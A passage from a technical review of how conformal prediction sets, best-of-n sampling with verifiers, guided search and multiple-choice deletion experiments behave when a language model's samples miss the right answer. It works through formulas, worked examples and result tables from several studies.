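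If there are too many calibration questions for which the model never produces an acceptable answer, no combination of thresholds passes, and the procedure correctly reports that it has no valid setting. But if such questions are few enough to fit within the tolerance, the procedure samples as usual on each one until it meets the stopping rule or reaches the limit, then returns a set of wrong answers with no warning. When the set's confidence is the highest quality score among its answers, one fluent wrong answer can score high enough to end the sampling after a single draw.

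A set of answers chosen from the samples fails whenever none of the samples is acceptable, so the failure rate has a minimum. Some earlier methods assumed that the right answer was always among the samples, which *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes as unrealistic. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the minimum from the share of calibration questions with no acceptable sample. Across six datasets and five models, its sets typically missed target failure rates below the minimum and met those at or above it. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but by less and less.

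A larger model's samples may miss the right answer almost as often as a smaller model's. Azizi drew 50 answers per question from Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. Recall rose from 77.3% to 84.3% on TriviaQA, but only from 35.0% to 36.6% on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

*MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits on how often the samples contain no acceptable answer and how often filtering removes the acceptable answers they do contain. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 13.5% of questions had no acceptable answer among five samples, and 7.6% had none among 20. If filtering then removes every acceptable answer for at most 10% of the questions that have one, the total failure rate with 20 samples is at most 0.076 + 0.924 × 0.10, or about 17%. These figures depend heavily on how closely an answer has to match the reference. Under the loosest standard in the paper,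 only 1.1% of questions had no acceptable answer among five samples, and 0.4% had none among 20.

### A label for everything not sampled

Noorani and colleagues avoid the floor by adding a label, "Everything Else", which covers every answer the model did not produce. They count a set as successful if it contains either the right answer or this label. A system can therefore reach any target, if necessary by attaching the label to every set. Labeling every set would be useless, so their method, CPQ, tries to use the label as seldom as it can. CPQ uses the missing mass at two points.

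The first is the stopping rule. CPQ stops sampling a question when the estimated reduction in missing mass from one more sample falls below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the average number of samples per question stays within a budget. The estimated reduction is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that occurred exactly twice. For the ten samples split 6, 2, 1, 1, this is 2 × 1/100 = 0.02.

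The reduction can be small even when the model still has new answers to give. N₂ is 0 when ten samples are identical, and also when all ten differ. When they all differ, nearly everything is still unseen, but the answers are so widely spread that one more sample would hardly help. The rule stops sampling in both cases, which saves the budget for questions where sampling is more productive.

The estimated missing mass also affects what goes into the final set. Each sampled answer gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and the label for unsampled answers gets 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Items with lower scores enter the set first, so every sampled answer comes before the label. Calibration then sets the threshold in the usual way, using the label's score when the model did not produce the right answer.

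Suppose the target is 90% and the samples contain the right answer on 80% of the calibration questions. To reach the target, the threshold has to admit the label on half of the remaining questions, starting with those that have the highest estimated missing mass. If half of these remaining questions have an estimate of 0.3 or more, the threshold is 1.7, and CPQ adds the label to every new set with an estimate of at least 0.3. It would not add the label for the samples that split 6, 2, 1, 1, because their estimate is 0.2.

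Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with the procedure of Quach and colleagues (CLM) and with a later variant, SCOPE-Gen. They added an "Everything Else" label to the other two methods, which both lacked one, and limited CPQ to a similar number of samples. The tasks were recognising geometric shapes from drawing code, reasoning about dates and solving school maths problems from GSM8K. The table gives the share of sets that contained the "Everything Else" label.

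| Task | Target | CPQ | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Shapes | 90% | 76% | 77% | 93% |
| Dates | 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |
| Dates | 90% | 72% | 63% | 92% |
| GSM8K | 90% | 0% | 54% | 10% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |

CPQ usually included the label in fewer of its sets, and the advantage was largest at targets the model could nearly reach without it. With a 90% target on shapes and dates, about three-quarters of CPQ's sets contained the label. On dates, CLM included it in fewer sets at that target, but only 84% of its sets succeeded.

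Rare use of the label can also mean that the system gives no warning when the right answer is missing. On GSM8K with a 90% target, none of CPQ's sets contained the label, and 89% contained the right answer, so the other 11% were wrong without warning. A 90% target allows failures on 10% of questions, and those failures can all be on questions with no right candidate. In the worked example above, half of the questions with no right candidate get no label, and the guarantee still holds.

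CPQ's guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities don't match the truth or the missing mass is a poor sign that the right answer was omitted. In the second case, calibration compensates by adding the label to more sets. Azizi ran CPQ's calibration step on the 50 answers per question, without its adaptive sampling and with a 90% target. In 24 of the 29 model-dataset pairs, every set got the label. On average, 85% of sets had the label, and the right answer was missing from the samples in 38% of those cases.

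The scoring rule explains this result. When no answer occurred exactly once, the estimated missing mass is 0 and the label scores 2, the maximum. If more than 10% of all calibration questions have an estimate of 0 and a missing right answer, the threshold has to rise to 2, and then every set gets the label. Azizi's trained detector added the label to 46% of sets, and the right answer was missing in 57% of those cases. The combined success rate was still 92%.

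### Guarantees for the average question

All these guarantees are averages over questions like those used for calibration. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and their sets always contain a right answer, while the sets for the hard 20% contain a right answer only half the time. The overall rate is 80% + 10% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. For someone who asks only hard questions, the rate is 50%. Quach and colleagues list among their method's limitations that the guarantee need not hold for a particular type of input.

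For the same reason, the only answer in a set may have less than a 90% chance of being right. Sets with several answers may contain the right one more often and make up the difference.

The average holds only while the mix of questions stays the same. If the share of hard questions in the example rises from 20% to 60%, the success rate falls to 70%, even with the same model and thresholds. That share could rise just because people start looking up the easy answers elsewhere. The guarantee also requires prompts to be independent, but in a conversation each prompt depends on the previous ones.

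Real datasets differ by more than in this example. When Azizi calibrated sets to a 90% target without a catch-all label, Qwen3-8B's sets contained the right answer for 81% of TriviaQA questions and 37% of SimpleQA questions. These percentages equaled the recall of the samples, as happened in 16 of the 18 pairs of model and dataset overall. Calibrating on a mixture of the two datasets would have produced a single average and hidden the difference.

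One remedy is to calibrate separately for groups of questions. Azizi trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the samples would contain the right answer, and calibrated only on the questions where it predicted that they would. Let ρ be the share of this group whose right answer is missing after all. For a tolerance α, the chance that a set contains the right answer is then

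$$1-\alpha-\rho \;\le\; P(\text{right answer in the set} \mid \text{predicted present}) \;\le\; 1-\rho$$

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the sets for this group succeed between 70% and 80% of the time, so even they cannot reach the 90% target. In the experiments, the average was 74% for the selected questions and 65% for all questions. The classifier picked out questions that the models were more likely to answer, but it did not add any right answers to the samples. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, 19 of 20 runs still failed Azizi's check against the target.

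Narrower groups would make the guarantee more specific to each question, but each group needs its own calibration questions. A 90% target requires at least nine per group, and with fewer, the rule has to return every sampled answer.

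## Best-of-n sampling and verifier-guided search

A verifier that can reject candidates gives a system another way to detect that the right answer is missing, because it should then reject them all. How often it does so depends on the rate at which it accepts wrong answers and the number of candidates it checks.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a right candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A sample is then both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted candidate is right:

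$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

If 1% of samples are right (p = 0.01) and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers (t = 0.95) and 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02), then out of 10,000 samples it accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 32% of the answers it accepts are right, even though it rarely makes either kind of mistake.

*Odds Law* (2026) states the same rule in odds form, where an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. When t equals f, an acceptance leaves the odds unchanged. Here t/f is 47.5, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of about 1 to 2. Reaching 90% confidence from the same starting point would require a ratio of 891, which at t = 0.95 means an f of about 0.001.

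If the generator cannot produce the right answer, p is 0 and every accepted candidate is wrong. More sampling then only gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong one. If the verifier accepts each wrong candidate with probability f, it accepts at least one of n with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For f = 0.02, that is 18% with ten candidates and 87% with 100.

Iyengar extends the calculation to a system that draws N samples and submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If a = pt and s = pt + (1 − p)f, the chance of submitting a right answer is

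$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and a/s is the acceptance formula above. The proof relies on the fact that picking an accepted candidate at random is the same as shuffling the candidates and submitting the first one that passes. For the example verifier, the formula gives these results:

| Samples | Recall | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | No answer |
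|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 17% | 74% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 32% | 68% | 0% |

Extra samples never lower the chance of success on a single question, but they cannot raise it above a/s, or 32%. With few samples, false acceptances reduce success only slightly. At ten samples, this verifier succeeds 8% of the time, while one with the same t and no false acceptances would succeed 9% of the time.

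The formula assumes that candidates for the same question are independent. Iyengar notes that duplicates and near-duplicates break this assumption and may bias the predictions, especially when N is large. If all 100 wrong candidates were copies of one answer and the verifier treated copies alike, the chance of a false acceptance would be 2% instead of the 87% calculated for independent candidates. Real samples fall between these two cases.

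A second verifier would multiply the odds again if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Iyengar tested this with eight LLM judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The judges accepted wrong answers 51% of the time on average. If each had done so independently at that rate, at least six would have accepted about 15% of the wrong answers, but at least six accepted a third of them.

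Whether taking the majority vote of several judge calls helps depends on how it changes f, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, relative to t, the rate at which it accepts correct ones. Iyengar proves that, with many samples, majority voting lowers the ceiling on success exactly when it multiplies f by a larger factor than t. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied f by 1.052 and t by 1.026, and success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, f fell by a quarter while t rose by 7%, and success with 64 samples increased by 4.8 points.

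A verifier can also lower the solve rate when there are too few samples. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an agent with one attempt per problem solved 32.5% of them. Submitting only patches that a verifier scored above 0.5 lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the system had no second attempt when the verifier rejected a good patch. Iyengar proposes measuring p, t and f on a small set of labelled problems and using the formula to choose the number of samples and checks. The resulting plans came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

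### Accepted answers get worse as sampling continues

The reliability of an accepted answer depends on the number of samples when questions vary in difficulty, though not on any single question. Suppose the example verifier works on a set in which half of the questions have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0. With one sample per question, 94% of accepted answers are right, because nearly all of them come from the easy half. With 100 samples, the verifier also accepts a wrong answer on 87% of the impossible questions, and only 52% of accepted answers are right. A developer who measured 94% with one sample and then increased the number of samples would have a badly overconfident system.

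Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They used the unit tests from HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against the much larger hidden test set of HumanEval+. One accepted program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, wrongly converted decimals to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. The tasks divided sharply into easy ones, which models solved within a few attempts, and hard ones, where programs passed later and were more often wrong.

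A wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave a system 1 point for a right program, 0 for no program, and a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though the score did not count the compute used by each attempt.

On a single question, a system with this scoring should either keep sampling until something passes or not try at all, because an accepted answer that is right with probability q is worth q − 4(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only if q is above 0.8. A finite number of samples can be best only over a mix of questions. In the half-and-half example, the best number is three, which averages 0.27 points per question, and the average is negative with 13 or more samples. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why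 the decline was steep for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and gradual for others.

They also found that a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong when the model was weaker. This limits how well many samples from a weak model can replace a strong one. If the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing program, no amount of sampling will make the weak model as accurate.

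Iyengar's results on the same data are consistent with this, even though the false positive rate they report rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. That rate is f, the share of wrong programs that pass, not the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are harder to catch. For example, suppose every right program passes. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 31% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. Because f changes with the generator, anyone who upgrades the generator has to measure f again. With reward models, f rises partly because a stronger model's answers all score higher. That part of the rise disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator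 so that 90% of its right answers passed.

### The top score rises with the number of candidates

A best-of-n system that submits the highest-scoring candidate has no accept step, so people often read the winning score as a measure of confidence. That score depends on how many candidates there were. Suppose the scores of wrong candidates follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score of n candidates is below x only if all n scores are, which has probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the share of the distribution below x. The expected top score and the chance that it exceeds 2 are then:

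| Wrong candidates | Expected top score | Chance that the top score exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | nearly 100% |

Only 2.3% of wrong candidates score above 2, but when all 100 candidates for a question are wrong, the highest score exceeds 2 in 90% of cases. A threshold of 2 therefore looks stricter in tests on single answers than it is when the system picks the best of 100. Developers have to set the threshold using the same number of candidates per question as the deployed system will use.

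A right answer may lose even when it is among the candidates. A right answer with a score of 2 beats 98% of wrong answers one-to-one. It also scores higher than the expected best of ten wrong answers, but lower than the expected best of 100.

More samples usually bring more right candidates as well as more wrong ones, and Yano and colleagues analyse which group produces the top score. If each sample is right with probability p, about np of n samples are right and n(1 − p) are wrong. The system succeeds if the highest-scoring right candidate outscores every wrong one. Going from one sample to two helps if a random right candidate outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many samples, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter.

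If both distributions are normal, the top score of a large group of m candidates is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The group with the larger spread eventually wins even if its mean is lower. So when right answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers have the larger spread (σ_w > σ_c), accuracy at first rises with n and then falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that the turn comes at about n* samples, where

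$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, n* is about 7 when the means differ by 1 and about 3,000 when they differ by 2. The formula gives the n at which the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one, which is not exactly the most accurate n. It assumes independent samples and uses an approximation for large n.

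The researchers compared the theory with the scores of six reward models on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers for each. Right answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases, and wrong answers often had the larger spread, so the conditions for a late decline in accuracy are common. In some settings accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory predicts.

Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no answer key. It fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the right answers, and stops sampling once the number of samples has passed n*. With one reward model whose accuracy often declined, the rule improved results where the decline occurred and used fewer samples. It would not detect that the right answer is missing, because it can still fit two curves when every candidate is wrong, and it assumes one of them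 represents right answers.

Iyengar reaches a compatible result for any distribution. As n grows, the accuracy of the top-scoring candidate approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the score range. For an accept-or-reject verifier, the limit is the share of right answers among all accepted candidates. Which is better depends on the scorer and the questions. On MATH-500, submitting the candidate with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method was right about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% for a single judge call.

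### Recall rises faster than selection

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, first measured the gap between recall and selection on a large scale. They drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 competition problems from MATH. Recall, the share of problems with a correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% (126 problems) with 10,000. They tried choosing an answer by majority vote, by highest reward, and by a vote weighted by reward. The method that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41% correct. With 10,000 samples, nearly every problem had a correct candidate, but the system still answered more than half of the problems wrong.

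Where the tests could check every sample, higher recall meant more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of GitHub software issues, the share solved by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. However, Brown and colleagues found that the tests gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of these issues, and that on 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

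Recall does not always rise as quickly as the average success rate would suggest. The same Llama model solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61% because, as Iyengar points out, the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped little, since the two mostly failed on the same problems. The eight Pythia models solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts each.

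Recall can also be misleading in both directions. It counts a right final answer even if the reasoning is nonsense. When Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with right answers to school maths problems, the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. But in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a blinded review found defensible reasoning in only a small fraction of the selected solutions with right answers. A verifier that checks reasoning would be correct to reject the others, even though recall counts them. Conversely, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed on only one of 128 school maths problems in 10,000 attempts, and that problem's answer key was wrong.

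Drawing more samples makes a right answer more likely to appear but no easier to recognise. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that if a selector has no information about which answer is right, extra samples do not provide any. The selector needs another source of evidence, such as running the code or a reviewer with relevant knowledge.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly selection among candidate answers gets worse as the verifier's verdicts become less reliable. A small model answered 512 school maths problems 32 times each, and the experimenters then reversed a random share of a perfect verifier's verdicts.

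| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Verifier with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| One sample, no selection | 20.9% |

About 23% of the questions had no right answer among the 32 candidates. On 97% of those questions, a verifier with a 10% error rate would accept at least one wrong answer if its errors were independent. A verifier that checked only the answer's format scored 21.3%, hardly better than no selection.

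Better selectors have narrowed the gap. In *V1* (2026), a model compared its own solutions in pairs, which raised accuracy on hard problems from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* reports that on Countdown, a number puzzle, selection errors fell from 24.7% with a majority vote to 3.1%, counting only prompts with both right and wrong samples.

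Repeating the same kind of check has a limited effect. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes an improved way for a model to rank 128 of its own candidates. Accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below recall across six settings. The paper separates ranking errors into random variation, which averages out over repeated checks, and bias, which does not. It estimates that bias accounts for 91–99% of the error as the number of checks grows.

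Even perfect selection fails when none of the candidates is right. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions about medical images 16 times each, and a second model checked individual claims in the answers. Recall, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 16, ranged from 61.5% to 82.1% across four question sets. Because the method only reorders existing candidates, it could not produce a right answer for the other 18–38% of questions.

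### How search prunes the right answer

Guided search uses the verifier before any solution is complete, so a verifier error can remove the right answer from the candidate set. Suppose a search has ten selection rounds, and in each the verifier keeps at least one promising partial solution 95% of the time. The chance that one survives all ten rounds is 0.95^10, or about 60%. In the other 40% of searches, every finished solution is wrong even though the generator had made a good start.

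Yu and colleagues measured the effect on school maths problems (GSM8K) and MATH, using two 7-billion-parameter generators. They tested both kinds of verifier, an outcome value model (which predicts final success) and a process reward model (which rates the steps so far). They compared the recall of guided search and plain sampling at the same number of finished solutions. At each step the search generated eight candidates for every one it kept, so it used more computation per finished solution.

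Guided search had clearly higher recall than plain sampling with one finished solution, but lower recall in every setting with 32. The table shows the difference in percentage points for the generator DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems of different difficulty. For the last row, the training data for the generator, the outcome value model and the process reward model contained no level-5 problems.

| Difficulty | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
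|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The loss tends to be larger on harder problems, the ones search is meant to help with. Plain sampling keeps every attempt, including a rare right solution, while guided search can discard that solution if the verifier scores it low.

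To find the cause, the researchers examined failed searches that used the outcome model, kept eight paths and considered 64 candidates per step. They completed each partial solution several times (four for GSM8K and 16 for MATH) and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to the generator if some step had no valid candidate, and to the verifier if it discarded all the valid ones. By this method, they traced 77–89% of failures to the verifier. The exact split is uncertain, because 16 completions can miss a path that rarely succeeds, and a flawed path can reach the right answer by luck. The verifier failed most often when few of the candidates were valid.

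Relying less on the verifier helped somewhat. Choosing the surviving paths at random, with better odds for higher scores, gave low-ranked valid paths a chance. This increased the share of rounds in which a valid path survived by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. Finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result changed that share by between −0.8 and +6.0 points. These figures are for single rounds, not complete searches.

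The mechanism is the same as in best-of-n, with each round comparing many partial solutions and favouring those whose scores are too high by luck. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses how much it helps to keep several paths. A search that keeps one path fails as soon as one hopeless path outscores all the good ones. Keeping eight makes failure less likely, because eight hopeless paths would have to outscore all the good ones, but the risk still accumulates over the steps.

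More elaborate search has not clearly solved the problem. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), several kinds of tree search failed to beat best-of-n even though they used more compute. The process reward model became less reliable as solutions got longer, and one of the most successful tree searches used the reward model's scores only for finished solutions.

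Pruning also makes the final confidence figure harder to interpret. The verifier has already selected the surviving solutions in every round, so it will tend to score them highly even if all of them are wrong. If a set of unguided samples often contains right answers that the search lacks, the verifier is probably pruning them.

### Checkers that accept no wrong answer

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so f is effectively zero. The acceptance formula then gives a probability of 1 that an accepted answer is right, for any p above zero. With p = 0.01, t = 0.95 and 100 samples, the system would submit a right answer 62% of the time and nothing the other 38%. With the f = 0.02 verifier, it submitted a wrong answer 64% of the time. When no candidate is right, the system now submits nothing, and more sampling raises the chance of a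 right answer without adding wrong ones.

When a search returns no verified proof, the statement may be false, the generator may not have found a proof, or the checker may have run out of time on a valid one. Stroebl and colleagues regard wrongly rejected proofs as a lesser problem, since one can usually keep sampling until a valid proof passes.

Few fields have a checker this reliable. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists proof assistants, test suites for code and answer keys as the main cases, and notes that a finite test suite can still pass a wrong program. In most real uses, a system has no such checker and must rely on selection.

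Even a proof checker verifies only the formal statement it is given. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a library of computer-checked results in statistical learning theory, written in Lean with the help of AI agents. Three of the target statements were mistranslations that could not be proved as written. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which fails if the curve can rise above the rectangle. The agents reviewed these statements several times without noticing the errors. They kept leaving Lean's placeholder for a missing step in the proof and proposed ever larger rewrites. A human found the errors by constructing counterexamples. The paper recommends reviewing every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and checking it again if a gap in the proof persists.

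In those cases the missing proof was at least a warning. There is no warning when a mistranslation happens to be true, because the checker accepts its proof. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists ways this can happen: the translation may drop an assumption, add a condition, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion. If a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, and 2% of its wrong attempts prove an easier statement than the one intended, f for the original question is again 0.02. With p = 0.01 and t = 0.95, an accepted answer is then right 32% of the time, as in the first example. Agreeing on the formal statement before sampling prevents this, provided that the statement is faithful.

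Even when a formal statement faithfully expresses a theorem, a valid Lean proof of it does not show that an argument written in ordinary language is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports a case in which a user gave ChatGPT-6 a flawed proof of a true theorem and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof, but it used a different argument, and the user's proof was still wrong.

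## Experiments that remove the right answer from a list

Researchers can also create an omission on purpose by deleting the known answer from a multiple-choice question and asking the model again. The question and the other options stay the same, so a change in the model's choice or confidence comes from the change to the list. Grading is easy because every original option that remains is wrong.

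The designs differ in what replaces the deleted answer. Some researchers add nothing, so the model has to pick a wrong option, and they record how confident it is. Others add a reject option such as "none of the above", or tell the model in the instructions that it may decline. Researchers also have to avoid revealing that an answer was deleted. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) deletes the answer before lettering the options, so that no letter is missing. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make multiple-choice lists the same length whether or not they contain the answer.

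### When "none of the above" is correct

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on MMLU, a collection of 14,042 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They compared three versions of each suitable question: the original, one with "none of the above" replacing the right answer, and one with it replacing a wrong answer.

Accuracy averaged 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. For 20 of the 28 models, replacing the right answer lowered accuracy by 30 to 50 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 did best, falling from 90.8% to 65.7%, while Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80.2% to 20.6%. Six models chose "none of the above" less than 25% of the time when it was correct, which is worse than random guessing.

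Deletion only works for questions with one definite answer. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is a fetus, but without that option, "an embryo" (the stage before) becomes a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o filter out such questions and compared its verdicts with human ones on a sample of 200. The two agreed on 72.4%, so some questions in the test may still have had a defensible answer on the list. (The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance and cannot be higher than the raw agreement, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

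The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects that call for judgement. The abstract gives 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, while the body of the paper gives 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. The figures conflict, but both sets show a smaller drop in mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a maths problem first and then look for its answer on the list, which makes a missing answer obvious, whereas in business ethics it has to weigh the options against each other, and one of them will always rank highest.

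People also find these questions harder. In an earlier experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was correct. This was a drop of about a third, compared with about half for the models, though the questions were different. Witnesses make a similar mistake when they identify someone in a police line-up that doesn't include the culprit.

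A model might do badly on such a test because it doesn't know the answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ruled this out in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They took the questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and left out those that test reasoning, such as maths. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, GPT-4o chose it 60–69% of the time. No other model chose it more than 52% of the time, and Llama 3 70B chose it only 23–31% of the time.

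The researchers then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. Llama 3 70B had picked the right option in every ordering, and it accepted at least 92% of the right options here, but it rejected only 37–44% of the wrong ones. This result is the basis for the hypothesis in the paper's title, that models choose the least incorrect option. A model can do that well with a very lenient standard for what counts as correct, and the leniency only shows when the right answer is missing. Llama's rate of accepting wrong answers (f in the previous section) was about 0.6, so if its errors on three wrong options were independent, it would reject all three about 7% of the time. It did better than that when it saw the whole list, but not by enough to be useful.

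*None of the Others* (2025), which makes nearly the same replacement to separate reasoning from memorisation, offers another explanation for such drops. It points out that exams often include this kind of option but seldom make it the right one, so a model that relies on remembered associations would avoid it. On this view, a low score may reflect habits learned from exams and not a failure to see that the options are wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also ran a version without the phrase, in which they replaced the right answer with meaningless tokens and told the model that it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so about 60% of the time, close to its score without examples in the other test, so exam habits probably explain little of its failure. GPT-4o-mini did so only 33% of the time.

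The wording of the option matters for some models. Tam and colleagues compared phrases and found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 32% of the time when the correct option read "None of the above" and 13% when it read "Answer not found". Familiar names can also make a model less likely to choose "none of the above". *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that when "none of the above" was correct on questions from MuSiQue, a factual question set, Qwen2.5-7B chose it 3.2% of the time and chose a popular name 67.5% of the time.

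Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions in all three versions, using pairs of right and wrong responses. Training raised the model's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when the phrase was a wrong option. The model had partly learned to choose the phrase more often. A test that used only lists without the right answer would have missed the drop in accuracy.

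### Confidence after the deletion

When "none of the above" was the correct answer, Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 48.7%, but the probability it gave to the letter it chose fell by only 0.03 on average. The six video models in *When No Answer Is Correct* stayed about as confident as usual after the right answer was removed. When "none of the above" was an option, they gave it a probability near zero in most cases.

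In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 500 MedMCQA questions. They asked five models for an answer and a confidence figure, first with the original four options and then with the right one replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which they counted as an abstention. The last column of the table shows the confident-error rate when the right answer was removed, with a confidence threshold of 0.8.

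| Model | Accuracy, answer listed | Mean confidence, answer listed | Abstained, answer deleted | Mean confidence, answer deleted | Confident errors, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.809 | 19.2% | 0.691 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.909 | 38.2% | 0.863 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 0.901 | 36.8% | 0.871 | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 0.987 | 23.8% | 0.998 | 76.0% |
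| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 0.908 | 15.6% | 0.970 | 82.8% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors. Only 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o therefore looks better on abstentions alone, but GPT-5 would be the better choice for a user who discards answers with a confidence below 0.8. That rule would also discard many of GPT-5's right answers, since its usual confidence is 0.81. The two small open models became more confident after the right answer was removed.

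The mean confidence scores include abstentions, for which high confidence is appropriate, so GPT-4o's 0.863 is not its average confidence in wrong answers. The prompt also changed between the two conditions, because it had to explain the new option. The result also depends on the measure of confidence. Mistral-7B's stated confidence was 0.998, but the average probability it put on its chosen letter was 0.657.

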